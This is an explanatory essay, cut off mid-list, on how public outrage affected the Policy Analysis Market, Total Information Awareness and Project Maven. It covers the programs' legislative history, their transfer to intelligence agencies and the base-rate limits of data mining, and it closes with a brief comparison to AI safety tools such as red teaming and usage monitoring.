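# How public outrage has ended government forecasting and surveillance programs, and what it implies for AI safety tools

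## What kinds of program are at issue, and what does it mean for outrage to end one?

The Policy Analysis Market was a United States Defense Department research project that would have let traders bet small sums on political and military events in the Middle East. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan publicly denounced it, and Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" (CNN, *Pentagon folds bets on terror*, 2003). The Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

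Two other American programs met similar anger. The Defense Department launched Total Information Awareness in 2002, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, to research ways of finding terrorists by searching enormous numbers of everyday records. Project Maven, which the department founded in 2017, brings artificial intelligence to military units, and some of its software picks out possible targets in drone and satellite video. Saying that outrage ended the program is fairly accurate for the Policy Analysis Market, only partly accurate for Total Information Awareness, and wrong for Project Maven.

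### Forecasting and surveillance

A forecasting program produces estimates about the future, such as the chance that a government will fall within a year. A surveillance program gathers or searches information about people and places to find something that already exists, such as a plot, a payment or a truck hidden under a tree. People tend to object to the two for different reasons. A forecast of an assassination can offend people because of its subject, even if it affects nobody's privacy. A search through bank and travel records offends them because it covers so many people, nearly all of them innocent.

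In 2003 one office of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) managed both kinds of program. *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, by Robin Hanson, a George Mason University professor who helped design the market, calls DARPA the Defense Department's "blue-sky research arm". DARPA pays companies and universities to try out ideas that may well fail. For the market project, it offered $100,000 for the first six months and $750,000 for a second phase of two years, and a small firm, Net Exchange, did the work with its academic partners. So when DARPA cancels a program, in practice it stops paying for it. The people, the software and the idea remain, and someone else may fund them.

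### How a price works as a probability

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract trades at $20 and pays $100 if a certain government falls by the end of the year, and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 30% values the contract at 0.30 × $100 = $30 and buys, expecting to gain $10 on average. A trader who puts it at 10% values the contract at $10 and sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. If the price settles at $20, an observer can read it as a 20% chance that the government will fall by the end of the year.

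Reading a contract's price as a probability assumes that traders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average winnings. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who spell out this assumption in *Prediction Markets* (2004), think it is reasonable when the stakes are small, and the Policy Analysis Market would have limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. The assumption can fail when the event would also change how much traders need the money. For example, an importer whose business would be ruined by a war might pay $30 for a contract on that war despite putting its chance at 20%, because the payout would serve as insurance.

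The cancellation itself produced an example when Tradesports, an offshore exchange, listed a contract paying $100 if John Poindexter, the retired admiral in charge of DARPA's Information Awareness Office, was out by the end of August 2003. Early trading implied a 40% chance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz recount that the price jumped to around 80 on 31 July, within minutes of the first reports that he would go. It fell back towards 50 in August while he stayed in his post, then closed at 96 on 12 August, the day of his resignation letter.

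Far more data on the accuracy of such prices exists now than in 2003. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades on two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices of political contracts were too close to 50% on both. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents on the dollar a week before the outcome corresponded to a true frequency of about 83%. For political contracts that far from the outcome, Le's correction multiplies the log-odds of the price, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 1.83. The same correction puts the $20 contract at about 7%, though this leaves out a smaller adjustment for overall bias towards yes or no. A price of $20 is therefore evidence that an event is unlikely, but only a rough guide to its probability.

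Combinations of events may be even harder to price accurately. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that Kalshi's bets on several sports games at once cost systematically more than the prices of the single games implied, and that the excess grew with the number of games. The Policy Analysis Market's designers cared most about combinations, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. They planned a different trading mechanism from Kalshi's, so the finding suggests at most that their market might have had a similar problem.

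### What data mining is

Data mining here means the automated search of large collections of records for patterns thought to signal an attack. The clearest public account of DARPA's version, Total Information Awareness, is an appendix to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). The records included car rentals, purchases of airline tickets and chemicals, and applications for passports, visas and driving licences. The program was to search the records of people in general for a suspicious combination of transactions and only then arrive at names, whereas an ordinary investigation starts with a suspect and collects that person's records.

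The hijackers of 11 September were the model for this kind of search. In flight training, they had shown interest in level flight but not in taking off or landing. They had also bought one-way tickets late and with cash, and received deposits from abroad. The combination looks alarming in hindsight, even if each act was lawful. Whether a computer could have spotted it beforehand depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common something is in the whole population. Terrorists are so rare that even a good test will wrongly flag many innocent people (false positives).

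DARPA's managers knew the privacy problem was serious and funded work on it. Their main idea was selective revelation, in which an analyst sees only anonymised results until a stated level of evidence and authority allows the release of names.

Project Maven automates the search of images because there were too few analysts to look through them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that in 2022 a single analyst would have needed 85 years to look through one day's images from the company's satellites.

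### Five things that "ended" can mean

Outrage is public moral anger strong enough to make officials or executives act, whether or not it is well founded. It differs from a finding that a program broke the law. DARPA gave Congress a long list of statutes that Total Information Awareness would comply with, but the National Research Council judged that legal compliance did not answer the worries of policy makers and the public about so much surveillance power. The program lacked legitimacy, which is the acceptance by the public and its representatives that an activity is properly authorised, limited and accountable.

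Once officials or executives act, at least five different things can happen to a program, and newspaper accounts that call it "cancelled" often leave unclear which one did.

The activity may simply stop. This is what happened to the Policy Analysis Market, which never opened for trading.

A legislature may also cut a program's funding, only for the work to move to another agency. In the defence budget for 2004, Congress barred spending on Total Information Awareness and "any successor program", but the same section exempted certain tools for counterterrorism and foreign intelligence described in a classified annex. According to the National Research Council, which relied on reporting by the *National Journal*, much of the research then went to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. The money often continued under the same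 contracts.

A program can also be renamed. DARPA changed the name of Total Information Awareness to Terrorism Information Awareness while the program was still running, and its key projects were renamed again when they moved. A new name doesn't show whether the activity ended, and it usually accompanies one of the other outcomes.

Sometimes a program loses one contractor and continues with another. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over shortly afterwards. The project's main product is now a software platform called Maven Smart System. Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that a Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January.

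Lastly, private firms may do what the government no longer does. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, approved its first prediction market in February 2004, less than seven months after the Pentagon's cancellation in July 2003. Trading on the markets it supervises passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Not all of this is a consequence of the cancellation, because private exchanges already existed. Tradesports had offered a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by the end of June 2003. The private markets also do not cover the same subjects. Under a rule it approved on 4 December 2026, the commission expects to find that contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases,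 according to EconoTimes's *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

| Program | Outcome that fits best | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | The activity stopped | Private firms run markets, mostly on other subjects |
| Total Information Awareness | Congress cut the funding and much of the work moved, under new names | The privacy research did stop |
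| Project Maven | One contractor left and another took over | The program never ended, and it has grown |

### Cause, occasion and loss

Anyone who wants to learn from these cases has to distinguish the cause of a program's collapse from the event that set it off on a particular day. A cause is something without which the program would have survived, or at least survived much longer. The two are easy to confuse when officials cancel a program the day after critics denounce it.

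The uproar clearly prompted the cancellation of the Policy Analysis Market, but the underlying causes are less clear. Hanson writes that the Senate, though not the House, had already voted to give Poindexter's whole office no money because of privacy worries about Total Information Awareness (TIA). All of the office's research ended two months after the uproar, so the market would probably have lost its funding that autumn even if nobody had called it a betting parlour. But the uproar may also have helped end the rest of the office's work. On the day of the cancellation, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, in *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), called the decision a "step toward shutting down the entire TIA program".

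Anger was also mixed with other reasons for ending the program. The title of Wyden's statement is about waste, and he complained that $8 million was going to something "morally questionable" and "dubiously useful" while schools and fire departments went short. Dorgan, in the Senate speech *DARPA and the Futures Market* (2003), objected that the scheme was both offensive and of no value, and threatened to end it through the budget. Doubts about results had some basis. DARPA had acknowledged that it did not know whether enemies could manipulate such a market, and in an early trial a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over several days. Party politics is a weaker explanation. The loudest critics were Democrats under a Republican president, but John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, telephoned DARPA's director and announced that they had agreed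 to stop the program. Wolfers and Zitzewitz offer the believable explanation that the program was tiny and defending it would have used more political capital than it was worth.

We should also ask what the public lost when a program ended, compared with what would otherwise have happened rather than with what the program promised. If Congress was about to cut the funding anyway, the public lost only the remaining months of work. If the work carried on elsewhere, the loss is the difference between the version that ended and the version that survived. In the National Research Council's assessment, data mining continued in several agencies after Total Information Awareness ended, while research on privacy protection stopped and congressional oversight weakened, an uncomfortable result for the program's critics. The end of the Policy Analysis Market meant losing a test of whether traders could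 forecast instability in the Middle East, so nobody knows how much useful warning the country gave up, if any. The comparison should also include the harm avoided. Ending a planned search of everyone's records is not necessarily a loss if the search would have flagged thousands of innocent people.

### The AI safety tools open to the same reaction

The AI safety tools that invite comparison with these programs are used to find out how AI systems could do harm, or to catch people who use them to do it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help with serious harm, such as making a weapon or attacking computer systems. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults before others do. A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait, such as a tendency to deceive, so that they can study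 the trait, as medical researchers study animals with a disease. In usage monitoring, an AI company's software or staff review how people use its models in order to find misuse. Forecasts of AI harm use markets, surveys or expert judgement to estimate how likely a given disaster is and when it might come. Usage monitoring has the most in common with Total Information Awareness, since both search the activity of many innocent people to find a few wrongdoers. The rest are closer to the Policy Analysis Market, because they involve describing in detail something that people hope will never happen, or even building a small version of it.

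## How was Total Information Awareness stopped, and what carried on?

DARPA designed Total Information Awareness as a network on which analysts from different agencies could search many databases at once and share what they found. Searching everyday records, such as purchases, was the best-known part of the program, but several of its research threads had little to do with that. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) lists five threads: software for working together across agencies, structured searching of classified and open sources, finding links between people, places and events, better ways of displaying information, and a record of how past decisions had turned out. Privacy protection was a separate project.

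The Pentagon put the program's cost for 2003 at $10 million, while critics put it at more than $100 million. Belasco (2003), in *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, explained that both figures were roughly right. Combining tools into one system cost $10 million, and the 16 projects that might supply those tools cost $137.5 million. DARPA expected to have a prototype in three to five years.

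### John Poindexter and the Information Awareness Office

The program was largely the idea of John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan. In that job he had overseen the secret sale of missiles to Iran in exchange for American hostages, and the diversion of the proceeds to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. In 1990 a jury convicted him on five counts of deceiving Congress. An appeals court overturned the convictions because the prosecution had unfairly used testimony he gave Congress under immunity, according to InternetNews' *Terrorist Futures Site Sinks Poindexter*.

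By 2001 Poindexter was an executive at Syntek, a contractor that worked on early-warning systems for DARPA. The journalist Shane Harris, who interviewed him, tells the story in Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). On 15 October 2001 Poindexter presented his plan, "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism", to DARPA's director, Tony Tether. Tether offered to fund it if Poindexter returned to government to run it. DARPA opened the Information Awareness Office in January 2002 with Poindexter in charge. He had planned a classified program, but the office worked in public, which helped it attract new ideas.

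### From the first reports to the closure

For most of 2002 hardly anyone objected. John Markoff of *The New York Times* reported on the new office on 13 February, but there was almost no follow-up, according to a column in the archives of the Politech mailing list. On 2 August Poindexter described the work in a public speech, *Overview of the Information Awareness Office* (2002).

The trouble began on 9 November, when Markoff (2002) wrote of "a vast electronic dragnet" in *Pentagon Plans a Computer System That Would Peek at Personal Data*. Five days later William Safire, a conservative who had once worked for President Nixon, warned in his New York Times column *You Are a Suspect* (2002) that every credit-card purchase, prescription and website visit would go into one enormous database within weeks if Poindexter got the power he wanted. Even a prototype was years away, but Safire was closer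 to the truth about the data, because Poindexter had said in his August speech that the "transaction space" was a significant new source to mine.

The office had also presented itself badly. Its logo showed an all-seeing eye on top of a pyramid, looking down at the globe, with the Latin motto *Scientia est potentia* ("Knowledge is power"). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described the logo in detail to show what the program was for. Taylor, a columnist who thought the alarm was exaggerated, still called the display foolish in *Big Brother and Another Overblown Privacy Scare*. After Safire's column, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld barred Poindexter from speaking in public, so the program lost its main advocate just when someone needed to explain it.

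In January 2003 the Senate adopted restrictions that Senator Wyden had proposed. According to MSNBC's *Senate limits Pentagon 'data-mining'* (2003), privacy concerns had peaked that week because the FBI had indicated that it wanted to use the system inside the United States. The restrictions became law in February. Congress gave the administration 90 days to report on the program's plans, costs, likely effectiveness and effect on civil liberties. Without a report, funding would stop unless the President certified that reporting was impracticable and that ending the research would endanger national security. Congress also had to specifically approve any deployment of part of the system or its transfer to another agency, except for military operations overseas and foreign intelligence work against non-Americans. Belasco reported in March that the research was continuing, contrary to some newspaper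 accounts that the program was dead, and that DARPA had already committed $7.4 million of the year's $10 million.

DARPA delivered its report on 20 May and renamed the program "Terrorism Information Awareness". It said the old name had given some people the impression that the government would compile dossiers on citizens. The change convinced few critics. In the ACLU's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003), the union's technology director, Barry Steinhardt, called both the program and the way the government was promoting it "Orwellian". Wyden found that the report did not explain how the system would protect private information.

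In July, the House version of the 2004 defence budget only limited the program's deployment, which would have allowed research to go on (beSpacific, *Limitations on Total Information Awareness Program Deployment*), while the Senate version gave the program no money. The uproar over the Policy Analysis Market, another of the office's projects, followed at the end of the month, and Poindexter submitted his resignation on 12 August, effective on the 29th. An unnamed defence official quoted in The Washington Times (2003) said that anger about Iran-Contra had made it too difficult for Poindexter's ideas to get a dispassionate hearing. In his letter, quoted in CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap*, Poindexter regretted having failed to "reassure the public that we do not intend to spy on them". His departure did not satisfy opponents such as Senator Dorgan, who said in *Senators Want Poindexter's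 Shop Closed* (2003) that the issue was "preposterous ideas" and not Poindexter.

In September, negotiators from the two chambers adopted the Senate's position and ordered DARPA to close the office immediately, explaining only that they were "concerned about the activities" of the office. The order of events suggests that the market scandal helped persuade the House. Wyden gave this some support in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003), saying that the discovery of the market had given him an additional incentive to keep pressing. But the scandal cannot be the whole explanation, because the Senate had already acted.

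The House passed the final bill by 407 votes to 15 on 24 September, and the Senate passed it by 95 to 0 the next day. Little can be inferred from these totals about how many members opposed data mining, because the bill provided $368 billion for the whole Defense Department. Data mining did face real opposition in both parties, though. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley had asked for an audit in November 2002, and *Congress Dismantles Total Information Awareness Spy Program*, published by the ACLU, lists the American Conservative Union and the Eagle Forum among the ACLU's allies.

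### The case against the program

*Total Information Compliance* (2003), which the ACLU published the day before DARPA's report, gives the fullest version of the critics' argument. It starts from the principle that the government may not spy on people unless it has reason to suspect them in particular. If an analyst imagines an attack by someone who has recently bought several garden hoses, the computer has to check the purchases of everyone in the database to find such buyers. In the ACLU's view, each search therefore amounts to questioning all of those people without their knowledge or a chance to explain a coincidence.

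Hiding names until a search produces a match does not remove this objection. The ACLU asks readers to imagine that government computers transcribed every telephone call in the country and alerted the authorities only to suspicious ones. No official would hear the other calls, yet people would still feel monitored and speak less freely, especially when criticising the government.

The ACLU also wanted Congress to judge the system by what it could do, not by what its builders intended. DARPA would hand over the finished tools, so its assurances could not bind the FBI or any other agency that used them. The assurances also kept changing. Tether told a House subcommittee in May 2003 that he did not think DARPA had ever spoken of using transaction data held by private companies, although its own charts had listed many kinds of such data. Once an agency had the system, the ACLU expected it to seek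 more records and to extend the system's use from terrorists to murderers and then to thieves. DARPA promised to obey existing privacy law, but that law hardly restricted the government's access to records held by companies. The FBI reportedly already had an $8 million contract with ChoicePoint, a firm that sells personal data.

Wyden at first sought limits on the program, and pressed for its closure only later in 2003. In his Senate speech of 15 January, *Office of Total Information Awareness* (2003), he complained that the program was going ahead without congressional oversight or clear rules, and could become a pack of "virtual bloodhounds". He wanted evidence of a threat to the country before officials took more intrusive steps, but he did not ask for an end to the research. In an article for Roll Call, *Surveillance Program Tramples Rights* (2003), he wrote that supporters could still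 come back to Congress and show why new threats justified going further.

The Pentagon's own auditors later agreed with much of this. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (December 2003) did not conclude that anyone had violated privacy rules, but it found that DARPA had not carried out a privacy impact assessment, a formal study of how a new system will handle personal information. It also found that senior officials had given the program little oversight at first and had taken specific action on privacy only after Congress and the public began to ask questions. Tether replied that no rule required an assessment and that DARPA was not building a system for domestic law enforcement. The auditors accepted the first point, but the second is hard to reconcile with the statement of his superior, Under Secretary Edward Aldridge, that law enforcement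 agencies would receive the tools if they proved useful.

Research and operational use were also less separate than DARPA's assurances implied. DARPA told Congress that its tests used only artificial data or intelligence that the government had lawfully obtained. According to Belasco, though, the data at the Army's test site included lawfully held information about Americans. Harris found that some agencies had begun using the network in real operations. In 2003, investigators at Guantanamo Bay gave detainees' interrogation reports to analysts, who used the program's software to look for hidden connections between them.

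The ACLU's argument about capability is perhaps its best, but it applies to any powerful search tool, including those the police already had, because any such tool could do harm in the wrong hands. So the argument supports strict, enforceable limits on use at least as well as it supports a ban on research. Wyden's February amendment tried to set such limits, but Congress gave it only seven months to work.

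### What Congress prohibited, and what it allowed

Congress ended the program in section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for 2004, which became law on 30 September 2003. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) contains the section's text and the negotiators' explanation.

Clause (a) bars agencies from committing money from "this or any other Act" to the program, so the Pentagon could not pay for it from a different budget. The same sentence exempts the tools in the classified annex. It describes them vaguely as "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools", so an ordinary reader could see that Congress had spared something but not what it was. The money for these tools came from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the budget of the intelligence agencies.

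Clause (b) limits what agencies could do with the tools that survived. They could deploy them only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". This left several gaps:

- The limit covers deployment and implementation. It does not mention research, so agencies could go on developing the tools.
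- It gives no protection to foreigners living in the United States.
- Congress did not define "against". If a computer searches millions of Americans' records to find one foreign suspect, the ACLU's reasoning implies that the search is against everyone in the database. An agency could answer that it is only against the suspect.

Clause (c) defines the program to include both of its names, "any successor program" in any part of the government, and the components that DARPA had developed. On its own, this definition would have made it illegal to move the components elsewhere under new names, but the exception in clause (a) made the transfers possible.

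The negotiators also let four projects stay at DARPA, saying they were not part of the program. One dealt with early signs of disease outbreaks, two with different kinds of wargaming, and one with automatic processing of foreign-language speech and text. But the Inspector General counted three of the four as originally part of the program.

The lawmakers and civil libertarians who celebrated in September knew about the exception, so Harris seems unfair in suggesting that they might have missed the fine print. Wyden discussed the exception with a reporter on the day of the Senate vote and took it to mean that law-abiding Americans would not be "spied on on American soil". The ACLU mentioned the separate classified program in its victory statement. Senator Daniel Inouye openly defended the surviving work, saying it had all the usual intelligence safeguards for citizens' civil liberties. If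 the critics knew how much of Poindexter's program had continued under the exception, they could not say so publicly.

### What moved to the intelligence agencies

Five months later, the Associated Press published the first substantial account of what had carried on. *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that some of Poindexter's projects had gone to intelligence offices. Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, said the whole action "looks like a shell game". People with direct knowledge of the contracts said the surviving projects included some of the 18 data-mining projects in a group called Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery. Congressional officials would not say which projects had survived.

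Harris obtained documents that supplied many of the remaining details. The new sponsor was the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small research office inside the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA). George Tenet, the director of the CIA, had founded it in 1998 on the model of DARPA, and it worked for all the intelligence agencies. Harris said in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* that ARDA had kept the same contractors and technical specifications. He thought the two largest pieces to move, the core prototype and a set of analysis tools called Genoa II, made up most of the program.

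| Part of Poindexter's office | After September 2003 |
|---|---|
| Core prototype system | Moved to ARDA as "Basketball" |
| Genoa II analysis tools | Moved to ARDA as "Topsail" |
| Experimental network | Moved to ARDA as the Research Development and Experimental Collaboration network |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Some of the 18 projects moved |
| Disease warning, wargaming, speech and text | Stayed at DARPA |
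| Privacy technology and audit trails | Ended |

The network kept growing more important to its users after the move. It had 23 connection points and 320 users in August 2003, shortly before the closure. By December 2004, the NSA alone had at least 15 connection points. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, another large user, praised the network for letting analysts search many streams of data they could not reach before.

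Still, the closure did more than change the projects' names. Doug Lenat, whose company Cycorp had worked for Poindexter, told Sniffen that it had left an "enormous seven-figure deficit in our budget". It also made public scrutiny harder, because DARPA had published its plans and invited contractors to conferences, whereas ARDA's budget was secret. Poindexter told the magazine Chief Security Officer (2004) that the program had gone away in name only. That is too strong, given what ended, but it is closer to the truth than Wyden's announcement that "the lights are out".

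Congress also left a similar program alone. In September 2002, two months before the controversy began, ARDA had awarded $64 million in contracts over three and a half years for a program called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. At least six of the contractors also worked for Poindexter, and former officials told Harris that the program was a spin-off of Poindexter's work. ARDA said that it gave its researchers no government or private data and obeyed privacy laws, though DARPA had given Congress similar assurances. Aftergood attributed the program's survival to its low profile and the lack of a polarising figure like Poindexter (*TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On*, Secrecy News, 2003).

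The comparison with the ARDA program is good evidence for that explanation, though it can't prove it. If the technology alone had caused the collapse, the ARDA program should have been in danger too. Its survival suggests that Poindexter's reputation and the publicity around Total Information Awareness, including its name and logo, contributed heavily to its collapse. The outcome also gives officials a bad incentive to avoid explaining such programs in public, since the office that did so lost its funding while the other kept its own.

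### The connection with the NSA's surveillance

The NSA's program of eavesdropping on Americans without warrants began before Total Information Awareness, so it did not start as that program under another name. President Bush signed the order behind it on 4 October 2001, eleven days before Poindexter made his proposal to Tether and three months before Poindexter's office existed. The NSA had also been developing its own analysis systems since the late 1990s. Harris was writing soon after the public learned of the eavesdropping, when it was natural to suspect that the two programs were the same.

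Poindexter met the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, in late 2002, and the agency began connecting to Total Information Awareness's experimental network early the next year. Two former officials told Harris that the NSA had tried some of the program's tools on its own data, apparently without Poindexter's staff knowing. The results were poor, and one of the officials said the tools crashed under the volume of data.

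It is not known whether later versions of the tools helped the NSA analyse Americans' calls and emails. Robert Popp, Poindexter's deputy, said nobody had used them for domestic surveillance under the program he helped run. He said he could not speak for what the NSA did on its own, but he thought such use was plausible. At a Senate hearing in February 2006, Wyden asked whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and the FBI's director both said they did not know. Hayden offered to answer in closed session.

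None of this evidence shows that the NSA's surveillance grew out of Poindexter's program or depended on the tools Congress spared. But by mid-2002 the NSA was already secretly collecting huge amounts of telephone and internet data, and it continued while the public and Congress argued about Poindexter's prototype.

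## Could Total Information Awareness have found terrorists, and what was lost?

Nobody outside the government knows how well Total Information Awareness worked. DARPA proposed a way to evaluate it, but the National Research Council found no published results, and its committee knew of no secret ones. Any judgement must rest on arithmetic, a simulation and the record of a comparable program. These suggest that searching everyone's records for unknown plotters would probably have failed, but that some of the tools could have helped analysts investigate people they already suspected.

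### The base-rate problem

Suppose that 3,000 of the 300 million people in the United States are plotting attacks, and that a computer test catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test finds 0.99 × 3,000 = 2,970 plotters, but it flags 0.01 × 299,997,000 = 2,999,970 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a plotter, because innocent people outnumber plotters by about 100,000 to one.

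A second test of the same quality, applied only to the people the first one flagged, helps a great deal if the two tests' errors are independent, and a third such test would nearly solve the problem.

| Independent tests passed | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Plotters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,970 | 2,999,970 | 0.1% |
| Two | 2,940 | 30,000 | 9% |
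| Three | 2,911 | 300 | 91% |

But the tests are probably not independent if they all use the same records. The first test will flag a student pilot who travels at short notice and pays cash, and the second probably will too, for the same reasons. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the innocent people flagged by the first, instead of 1% of them, about 1.5 million innocent people would still be flagged and only one alarm in 500 would be true.

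In January 2003 the policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, told the Senate that even a system that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people could misidentify as many as 3 million citizens a year if it ran every month. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that the estimate assumed that each month's errors would fall mostly on new people, which could exaggerate the total as much as tenfold. If the same people are flagged every month, repeated screening harms fewer people, but it also does less to clear the innocent.

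### Ranking linked groups in stages

The program's defenders accepted the arithmetic but said that no sensible system would work this way. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, gave the Senate a similar calculation, in which a test with 99.9% accuracy flags 2,997 plotters and 299,997 innocent people. He argued that such calculations wrongly assume the government would judge everyone by a single test. A real system would start with a group in which plotters were likely to be more common, screen it with little effort, and look at more sensitive data only for the people who remained. It could then follow links from the suspects it found to associates whom the earlier stages had missed. For example, a computer might find frequent-flyer accounts that several people share, then search only those accounts for a telephone number that terrorists had used.

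Ted Senator, who managed the Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery projects for Poindexter, described the task as finding "dangerous groups of needles hidden in stacks of needle pieces". He added, in remarks that Sniffen quoted, "We must track all the needle pieces all of the time." The second remark tends to support the ACLU's complaint that such a search covers everybody.

Jensen and his co-authors, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts with DARPA funding, tested the idea in a simulation. They created 1,000 groups of five people, each group with a 2% chance of being a terrorist cell. Each person had four links, such as calls or payments, and on average half of these were to people in the same group. They also gave each person a random suspicion score from a bell curve, with the average for terrorists 1.5 standard deviations higher than for innocent people. These settings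 imply that a randomly chosen terrorist would outscore a randomly chosen innocent person about 86% of the time.

In the second round, the computer replaced each person's score with the average of that score and the scores of everyone linked to that person. Innocent people who had scored high by chance were mostly linked to innocent people with low scores, so their scores fell. Terrorists who had scored low by chance were often linked to high scorers, so their scores rose. The new ranking was better than the old one whatever cutoff score the researchers used to separate suspects from everyone else.

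They also tried collecting links only for the 2% of people with the highest first-round scores, and then for the people linked to them. Accuracy fell but stayed moderately high, and the system needed complete records for only about 10% of the population.

The simulation is a good answer to the claim that false alarms must always overwhelm such a system, but it is weak evidence that a real one would have worked. About one simulated person in 50 was a terrorist, compared with one in 100,000 in the example above. Using only the first-round scores, catching half the plotters in a country of 300 million would mean flagging about 20 million innocent people. Averaging would reduce that number, but it starts very high. And 10% of the country is 30 million people, although an agency could begin with far fewer than the top 2%.

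Jensen and colleagues acknowledged other limits and said they did not mean to show that any proposed system could be effective. Their method gives almost no advantage against lone attackers. It also assumes that first-round errors are unrelated to the links between people, which they thought was almost certainly false in many cases. For instance, members of an innocent family may all have the trait that raises suspicion, so averaging makes the whole family look guilty. Terrorists can also stop calling each other, use false identities or create misleading links.

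Taipale answered the last point by arguing that avoidance can be visible. British forces hunting the IRA often watched the side roads near a roadblock to see who turned off. That works when a driver has to travel, but a plotter who stops telephoning his associates may leave nothing to observe.

### Searching without examples

A system also has to learn what a plot looks like. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, thought this was impossible. Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. They pointed out that credit-card companies can learn from many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen only once or twice every few years and are each planned differently. Without examples, a computer can only look for unusual behaviour, and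 terrorists can avoid detection by behaving normally.

Jonas and Harper's main example was an experiment by Hank Asher, whose company Seisint sold information about people. In the days after 11 September, Asher searched its databases for people with traits that he thought suggested terrorism, including their ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the names were wrong. That understates the result, because one hijacker in 240 names is tens of thousands of times better than chance, and the FBI could have checked 1,200 people. Their stronger point is that Asher made the list after the attack, when he already knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated, so nobody knows whether he could have made it beforehand.

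Taipale thought a system could learn from the things terrorists do before an attack, such as stealing identities, moving money and buying weapons, which are much more common than attacks. This is a reasonable answer to the shortage of examples, but most people who steal identities aren't terrorists, so the system would still produce false alarms.

In 2008 the National Research Council mostly sided with the critics, concluding that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. Its main reason was that most unusual behaviour is harmless. People visit new places, withdraw more money than before and call people they have never called. The council explained in an appendix that the more kinds of behaviour a computer considers together, the more unusual everyone looks. Ranking people instead of labelling them does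 not avoid the problem, because an agency still has to decide how far down the list to investigate.

The records would also have caused errors. Computers often miss that two records belong to the same person, or merge the records of two people with similar names. Commercial systems can tolerate these errors because companies can check them. For example, a bank can call a customer about a strange payment and learn from the answer. Counterterrorism officials seldom find out for certain whether their suspicions were right, so they have little information with which to improve their systems.

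The Council saw value in some kinds of data mining. It thought searches starting from a known suspect were certain to be very useful, and that looking for patterns from earlier attacks might expose a similar plot. It also considered software that saved analysts time on routine work useful. Total Information Awareness included tools of all these kinds, so the Council's verdict counts heavily against the program's most controversial part but much less against the rest.

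Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to follow leads, and the government had leads on two of the hijackers. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar had attended a terrorist planning meeting in Malaysia. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego telephone directory. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in late August 2001, it gave the job to one agent, marked it as routine and allowed him 30 days to open a case. Other hijackers shared addresses, a credit card and a frequent-flyer number, so a determined search starting from those two names might have found several more. Jonas and Harper admit that this too is hindsight, but the CIA did have the two names before the attack.

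### Selective revelation and the privacy appliance

DARPA hoped to make broad searches acceptable by hiding names for as long as possible. A panel of its advisers described selective revelation in 2002, and researchers at PARC, a Californian research centre, worked on a device called a privacy appliance to put it into practice. From the account by the National Research Council, a search would have gone roughly like this:

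1. The airline, bank or agency that holds the data keeps them. The appliance forms a barrier between the database and the analyst, and someone independent of the government operates its privacy controls.
2. The analyst sends a query, and the appliance checks what he or she is allowed to see (access control).
3. The appliance searches the records, combining several databases if necessary, and returns only a general answer, perhaps that 14 people fit the pattern.
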